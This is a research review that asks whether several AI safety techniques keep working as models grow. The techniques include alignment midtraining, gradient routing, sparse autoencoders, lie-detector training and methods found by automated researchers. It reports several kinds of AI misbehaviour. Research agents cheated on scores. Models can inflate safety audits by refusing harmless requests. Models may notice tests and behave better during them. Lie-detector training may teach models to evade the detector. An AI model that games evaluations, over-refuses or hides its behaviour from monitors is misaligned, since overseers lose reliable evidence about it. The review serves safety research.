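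The text used to train language models includes many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or escape control, and some researchers suspect that this teaches the models to behave the same way. Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented articles, stories and textbook passages about AI systems facing a choice. They did this during midtraining, which comes between the initial training on web text and the later stage that teaches skills such as reasoning. In their tests, models trained on text about misbehaving systems chose the aligned action about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% for models trained on text about well-behaved ones.

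OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training without any safety training. The documents came to about 340 million tokens, which added little to the training cost.

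On multiple-choice questions similar to the training documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original work. In realistic conversations, documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI mostly had similar effects, and the models trained on them did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems that give the model an opportunity to cheat, the models' averages did not differ significantly.

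OpenAI's result counts against this particular recipe in a modern training process, but it does not isolate the effect of model size, because OpenAI also changed several other things. It added reasoning training, used tests that were harder and less similar to the documents, and inserted the documents only during midtraining, whereas Tice and colleagues had also studied inserting them earlier, in pretraining.

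### What the earlier signs suggest

In the historical comparison, two features most often predicted correctly whether a method would work on larger models: its computation grows no faster than the network, and it works with any architecture. The table shows whether each of the five methods has these features, along with the trend in that method's own results.

| Method | Computation | Architecture | Effect at larger sizes |
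|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Favourable | Favourable | Holds or improves up to 5 billion parameters |
| Sparse autoencoders | Unclear | Favourable | Readable features, little practical gain so far |
| Automated researchers' methods | Favourable | Favourable | Mixed |
| Lie-detector training | Favourable | Favourable | Improves up to 405 billion, with matching data |
| Alignment midtraining | Favourable | Favourable | Fades on tests unlike the documents |

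The computation is unclear for autoencoders because nobody knows how many features a larger model needs.

Four of the five new methods have both signs in their favour, as did the older methods that later worked on large models. But one of the four is midtraining, whose larger test was disappointing. The signs indicate whether a method will run on a large model at an acceptable cost, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it will do any good there. It was already clear that methods that only add training data or a small classifier would run on large models.

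Gradient routing and lie-detector training are the best candidates of the five because their results hold up or improve as models grow, as those of early private training and adversarial training did. The trend covers a hundredfold range of model sizes for gradient routing and a four-hundredfold range for lie-detector training. The evidence is moderate for gradient routing and weaker for lie detectors, whose trend comes from one somewhat artificial dataset. A reader can always spot the lie from the conversation in that dataset, so a detector that reads the text would beat the lie-detector probe.

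The automated researchers' methods may have failed in April because they were tuned on one task and picked up its peculiarities. The methods that succeeded in August were tuned on several tasks, which may have prevented this. If so, the number of different tests used in the search predicts transfer better than model size does.

### Where the comparison breaks

A certificate with a given radius guarantees as much on a large network as on a small one. None of these five methods offers a comparable guarantee, so a better attack could change their results even if the model stayed the same. The most similar earlier methods are the uncertified defences of 2018, most of which failed within months at the same model size their designers had tested. A steady trend from small to large models does not rule out this kind of failure.

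The measures are also easier to game than certified accuracy, because a model can look safer on a conversation audit by refusing more. In the 32-billion-parameter search, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 on the overall safety scale, more than twice the winner's 22, but failed the check on refusing harmless requests.

The agents doing the research in these experiments also had reasons to game the score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly cases where an agent retrained the same model to try for a lucky result. Luck can raise the winning score even without cheating. If 150 equally good methods each get one noisy score, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Hidden benchmarks correct for much of this, provided that nobody uses them to choose the winner.

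Unlike a digit classifier, a capable language model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Larger models may be better at this, so improved results at larger sizes could mean either that the models are safer or that they are better at noticing tests. OpenAI raises the second possibility for midtraining, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more likely to suspect a test. The problem affects gradient routing less, because its tests involve retraining the model to see whether the removed knowledge returns. If the model were only hiding the knowledge, retraining would probably bring it back quickly.

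### The most informative next experiments

Gradient routing should be tested against an attack that grows with the model. Roland and colleagues could give the attacker the same share of the virology text at every model size, instead of the same number of tokens, and attack the models after ordinary chat and reasoning training. If removal still improves with size, the trend is real. The test should also include tasks that require virology, since the present results all measure only how well the model predicts text.

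Sparse autoencoders need to be compared with other methods on the kind of problem they might be best at. Researchers could plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes and ask separate teams to find it, some with autoencoders, some with probes and some with only the model's answers. If the teams with autoencoders found more than the others on the larger models, that would be a reason to revise the conclusions drawn from the 2025 results.

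The obvious follow-up for the automated researchers is to repeat the April production test with the August methods. Chen and colleagues could apply the winning method for each failure, unchanged, to models ranging from two billion parameters to a production model, then train those models further with reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. They have not tested whether the gains survive such training. Testing ten methods would give a much better estimate of the transfer rate than Anthropic's test of one.

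Researchers should next test lie-detector training on models of four or five sizes that they have trained to lie about something the conversation does not reveal. The key measurement is the share of lies the detector misses before and after lie-detector training. If that share grows during training, and grows faster in larger models, the method teaches models to evade the detector in the cases that matter most.

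Researchers need to test midtraining in a smaller, better-controlled experiment than OpenAI's. They could use models of two sizes, each with and without reasoning training. For each of these four combinations, they would train one version on each of the two sets of documents and a third on neither. Asking all twelve models the same questions could show whether size or reasoning training weakens the effect.
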